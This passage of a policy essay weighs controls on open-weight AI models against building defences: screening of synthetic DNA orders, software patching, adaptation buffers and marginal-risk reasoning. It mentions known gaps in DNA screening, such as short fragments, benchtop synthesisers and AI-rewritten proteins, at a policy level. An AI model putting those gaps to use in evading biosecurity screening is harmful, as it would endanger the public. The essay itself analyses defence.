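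How much privacy customers lose depends on what the company records. Hadley lists privacy and legal compliance among the reasons organisations choose open-weight models. A hospital may be willing to prove its identity to a cloud company but unable to let that company read patients' notes. Anthropic's September report shows how much a provider can learn from the content of requests. According to the report, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude, while those customers thought they were using another company's model. Anthropic therefore saw surveillance footage of one person in Chengdu, live passwords for a Russian government database and a Chinese company's internal plans.

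Even a bare list of customers can endanger the people on it. A journalist or dissident may rent a server to keep work away from a hostile government, which could demand or steal the cloud company's records. A state with a system like Mali's surveillance platform, which matched phone users against national registries, could make good use of a list of people who rent AI servers.

Governments could limit the intrusion by requiring checks only for customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models or who want cyber or biology safeguards lifted. The company would record the customer's identity and the amount of hardware, but not the content of requests. A student running a 32-billion-parameter model on one chip would be exempt, but the checks would also miss anyone using a small model for fraud. After an attack, investigators could find out who had rented the servers, but without access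 to the requests, they would have little chance of spotting an attack beforehand.

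## Which protections do not depend on few developers?

A person with a capable model on a private machine still needs other things to do serious harm. Starting an epidemic requires making the pathogen, and shutting down a hospital requires getting into its computers. Sytsma expects controls on models only to buy time, and argues that governments should use that time to strengthen defences at these later steps, where the inputs an attacker needs "may remain scarce and governable after the models themselves no longer are".

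Biological attackers usually need synthetic DNA, so its suppliers can help stop them by checking who is buying what. Hackers need a flaw in software, which the people who maintain that software can fix.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code is often short. The virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 bases, the chemical letters of the code, compared with 3 billion in the human genome. Laboratories routinely order DNA with a sequence of their choice from commercial suppliers. In 2002, microbiologists spent $300,000 building poliovirus this way. The materials would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

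A synthetic DNA supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. It can refuse a suspicious order and report the buyer. Screening works the same way whether the buyer got help from Claude, an open-weight replica or a textbook.

Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects, wrote for IFP that they and research partners had assessed more than 200 other points where somebody might stop a biological attack and found none as promising as DNA synthesis screening. Nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and an order for it is far better evidence of the buyer's intentions than the purchase of a pipette. The market is also fairly concentrated. About 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, and roughly 70% of them are in the United States, China and the European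 Union.

Screening doesn't have to cover every supplier to be useful. Suppose a share c of suppliers screen, their screening catches a share e of dangerous orders, and each refusal has a probability q of ending the attempt, because the buyer gives up or the police step in. A buyer who picks suppliers at random and keeps trying will eventually succeed with probability

P = (1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − q))

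The table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders.

| Suppliers that screen | Refusals have no consequences (q = 0) | q = 20% | q = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 93% | 84% |
| 50% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| 80% | 100% | 66% | 44% |
| 100% | 100% | 36% | 18% |

Refusing orders does not stop a buyer who can keep retrying without consequences, so reporting matters as much as refusing. The benefit of screening also grows faster as coverage rises. Similarly, in IFP's more detailed model, patchy screening has almost no benefit, but the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50–60%. IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen by 2030.

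These figures depend on buyers not knowing which suppliers screen, so IFP advises against publishing a list. The new American policy may make that harder to keep secret, because researchers have to know which suppliers the government has certified.

### Who screens, and does it work?

Leading suppliers of synthetic DNA have voluntarily screened orders for more than a decade, but many others do not. Screening costs money, and a supplier gains little from preventing a pandemic that nobody would trace back to it. IFP's own order for a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome was delivered to a shared office without any questions.

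The White House issued a stricter policy for screening synthetic DNA orders on 5 November 2026. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more bases with NIST-verified software, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding for up to five years. The previous framework, from 2024, let suppliers vouch for their own compliance, and independent tests later showed that some screened badly.

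The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money, who carry out an estimated 25% of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening to the private market. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes voluntary guidance in Britain, a stalled bill in New Zealand and a proposed EU law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. China has no national policy, although some of its largest suppliers screen voluntarily. American buyers account for 30–40% of worldwide purchases, so foreign suppliers would have a strong reason to comply with a law that covered the whole American market.

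The best evidence that screening can work comes from tests of the software. AI design tools can rewrite a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original, and in earlier tests rewritten sequences got past screening programs. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four programs after their developers had repaired them. Two reliably detected rewritten fragments as short as 50 bases, and the other two did better after upgrades.

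It is much harder to show whether screening deters attackers, because nobody is known to have built a biological weapon from synthetic DNA. A British cost-benefit analysis that IFP cites estimates that mandatory screening returns £3.50 for every £1 spent, but any such figure depends on a guess about how likely an attack is.

The main gap is that DNA doesn't have to come from the suppliers that governments are trying to regulate. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the biologist Kevin Esvelt points out that the American policy leaves out sequences shorter than 50 bases, which a buyer might assemble into longer ones. Up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make gene-length DNA. Some laboratories also own benchtop machines that print DNA. New machines will have to block any job that approved software hasn't cleared, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes in the same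 article that the rule doesn't apply to machines already in use. She adds that there are ways to make a dangerous pathogen without synthesising it from scratch.

DNA screening therefore assumes that few suppliers can make the material, and cheaper technology is weakening that assumption too. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who support screening, write in the Sentinel Bio post *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself and that synthesis screening as a whole may become less robust than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio has started a second programme to secure live pathogens, automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire.

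### Removing the flaws that hackers need

Software has no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker doesn't have to buy anything that somebody could withhold. But once defenders fix a flaw and everyone installs the fix, attacks that rely on that flaw stop working, whichever model wrote them.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that society has handled similar shocks before. When the first worms spread across the internet and teenagers could knock major websites offline, companies built safer browsers and operating systems, distributed patches faster and paid outsiders to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies also adopted fuzzers, programs that feed other software unusual inputs until something breaks, and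 that have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Although anyone can download a fuzzer, they became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can.

Programmers can also write software with fewer flaws to begin with. Many serious flaws come from programming languages that let a program read or overwrite the wrong part of a computer's memory. Google began writing new Android code in languages that prevent this, and reported in 2024 that such flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years. Preventing these flaws protects against any attack that would rely on them, including attacks nobody has thought of yet, but replacing the old code in banks and factories would take decades.

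These protections cover some organisations much better than others. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. They call Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's security grants important but insufficient, and want AI-assisted security testing for organisations that could never afford it themselves.

Installing patches is the weakest step. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts by spreading through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. The trusts needed staff to install the update, replacements for machines too old to receive it, and networks divided so that one infected computer couldn't reach the rest. A better model for finding flaws would not have provided any of these. Attackers can now use AI to turn a published fix into an exploit, as Lee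 did with Firefox, so a hospital that takes two months to update is in more danger than it was in 2017.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the preparation time before a frontier capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer".

Toner compares the falling cost of a given AI capability to a steady fall in the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous AI capability from everyone forever would likewise become more intrusive and less effective each year. Toner still supports modest delays, such as keeping new frontier models closed at first, because they lengthen the buffer before a capability spreads. Better forecasts also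 lengthen it by letting defenders start sooner.

Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for planning what defenders should do. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once a given number of people have it. Adaptive measures can avoid a harmful use, defend against it before it does damage, or remedy the damage afterwards. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep adapting. The table applies their framework to the two cases.

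| Aim | Biological attack | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Make it likely that police will trace the buyer | Prosecute ransomware gangs and seize their payments |
| Defend against it | Refuse the DNA order | Patch the flaw, divide up the network |
| Remedy the harm | Detect the outbreak early, distribute masks, treatments and vaccines | Restore systems from backups, run essential services by hand |

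### What would a government do in those months?

Suppose a frontier developer reports a new dangerous capability in January, and an open-weight model is likely to match it between May and August. A government that took Toner's advice might follow a timetable like this one.

| Time since the result | If the capability is hacking | If the capability is biological |
|---|---|---|
| First two weeks | Have a public institute confirm the result; tell software maintainers and operators of essential services what to expect | Have a public institute confirm the result; share the details confidentially with makers of screening software |
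| Months 1 and 2 | Get defenders access to the model; pay maintainers to write and check fixes | Test whether screening software catches what the model can design; repair any program that fails |
| Months 3 and 4 | Check that hospitals and utilities have installed the fixes; disconnect machines that can't be fixed | Require suppliers to install the repaired software; check stocks of protective equipment |
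| Until the open release | Rehearse recovery from a major attack | Rehearse the response to an outbreak |

Many of these protections would fail unless the institutions behind them already existed. The new American screening policy takes 340 days to come fully into force, longer than AISI's estimated four-to-seven-month lag for cyber skills, and the White House issued it 15 months late. NIST has to verify the screening software, but its duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. Low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccines, even though the vaccination campaign was the fastest in history. A government can use a buffer of a few months to update a screening database or speed up patching, but it can't create a screening system or a vaccine industry in that time.

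If an open-weight developer were the first to reach a dangerous capability and published the weights, defenders would get no time to prepare before it became widely available. Patched software and screening of DNA orders would still protect people in that case.

### The case for putting resilience first

Kapoor and Narayanan go further than Toner in their criticism of non-proliferation. They call it brittle because it relies on a single barrier, which could fail if one breakthrough made training much cheaper. Nuclear controls could restrict enriched uranium, but the core techniques for building AI are public. To keep AI scarce, a government would have to restrict open weights and even paid access to capable models, and would end up deciding what software people may publish. These restrictions would burden companies and honest users rather than criminals. In the 1990s the American government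 used export rules to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, but it later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

They also explain why governments neglect resilience even though few people object to it. Resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can pressure a handful of AI companies almost alone. This explanation weakens their case, because if the American government is bad at this kind of work, a policy that depends on it may fail as well.

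Defenders of open weights add that concentration is dangerous in itself. If three companies supply most businesses, one outage, security breach or policy change can affect all of them, and a government can control much of what people do with AI by controlling those three. Narayanan and Kapoor also warned in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that non-proliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. Wide access also helps people outside the leading companies. A small security team can search its own code without sending it to anyone, and academics can study a model's internal workings or build on it, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Qwen.

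Open weights only partly reduce this danger. Nobody can take a downloaded model away from its users, but fewer than a dozen companies train the strongest open-weight models, and any of them could stop publishing. The largest models also need rented servers, so their users still depend on a cloud company.

### The case for delay

Advocates of control reply that, for some harms, attackers have the advantage however well society prepares. Protecting a billion people against a new virus takes years, while a software company can send a fix to a billion devices overnight. IFP therefore wants to delay bad actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities, to allow time to prepare vaccines, treatments and protective equipment.

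Even a short delay can be valuable when the possible harm is very large. Suppose that making a biological capability freely available adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of an attack that kills a million people. Each month of delay then saves 1,000 lives on average. That has to be weighed against the benefits people lose by waiting, which could also be large if the same model helps to develop medicines. Restricting only the hazardous part of a model's knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do by filtering training data, would sacrifice much less of that benefit than withholding the whole model.

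The two camps disagree less about current policy than their slogans suggest. Kapoor and Narayanan consider voluntary tests before release a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders time, and they recommend better screening of synthetic DNA. On 3 June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials published GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) in favour of mandatory screening. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, signed it. The camps' serious disagreement is over compulsory limits on publishing weights, which would most burden developers who had done nothing wrong.

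### How much does a replica add?

Researchers can also apply the marginal-risk reasoning in the companies' competitor clauses to the release of a replica:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Kapoor, Narayanan and others proposed this test for open models in 2024. The comparison has to include web searches, textbooks, hired experts and every model already available. It also has to include existing defences, because a skill that works only against patched flaws adds nothing.

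Researchers can measure part of this by experiment. In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 people with no experience of biology spent eight weeks in a laboratory, some with access to language models from mid-2025 and some without. The models did not substantially help people complete the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, but people with access did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks. IFP thinks this is probably the last null result of its kind, and points out that models have improved since. Because the trial compared having a model with having none, it did not measure the marginal risk of a new replica, which depends on how much better the replica is than the models people can already download.

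Stronger defences reduce marginal risk even if no one restricts the model. Suppose a release gives 20 more people the skill to misuse synthetic DNA, and each refused order has a 50% chance of ending an attempt. Based on the earlier table, about 17 of the 20 would get the DNA if 30% of suppliers screened orders, and about nine would if 80% did.

The test can miss a cumulative increase in risk when releases come often. If ten models in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 10%, each increase looks tolerable, but together they multiply the number by 2.6. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools that OpenAI uses for biological risk, would show the total increase.

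### Where the views really part

Much of the argument depends on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* observes that this is hard to tell in advance, so supporters of open release and of restriction can each believe their policy is safer. They also often have different harms in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan draw most of their historical evidence from computing, where defenders can copy a fix at almost no cost. IFP is concerned with pandemics, where defenders can't do that. Somebody could reasonably favour open release of a model good at hacking and oppose it for one good at virology.

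People also disagree about how fast society can adapt, and there is evidence for both views: Mozilla repaired Firefox rapidly, but the hospitals hadn't installed a patch that was two months old. Money and planning can narrow the gap between fast and slow organizations, so the speed of adaptation depends partly on what governments do next and can't be determined from past cases alone.

The third disagreement is about how long the lag will be. If it stayed at two years, restrictions on the frontier could protect people while slow defences caught up. If it fell to one month, neither restrictions nor a buffer would achieve much, and people would have to rely on defences already in place. Toner accepts that buffers may prove too short, especially if several new threats arrive at once. New techniques might also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, and delaying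 releases would not prevent that.
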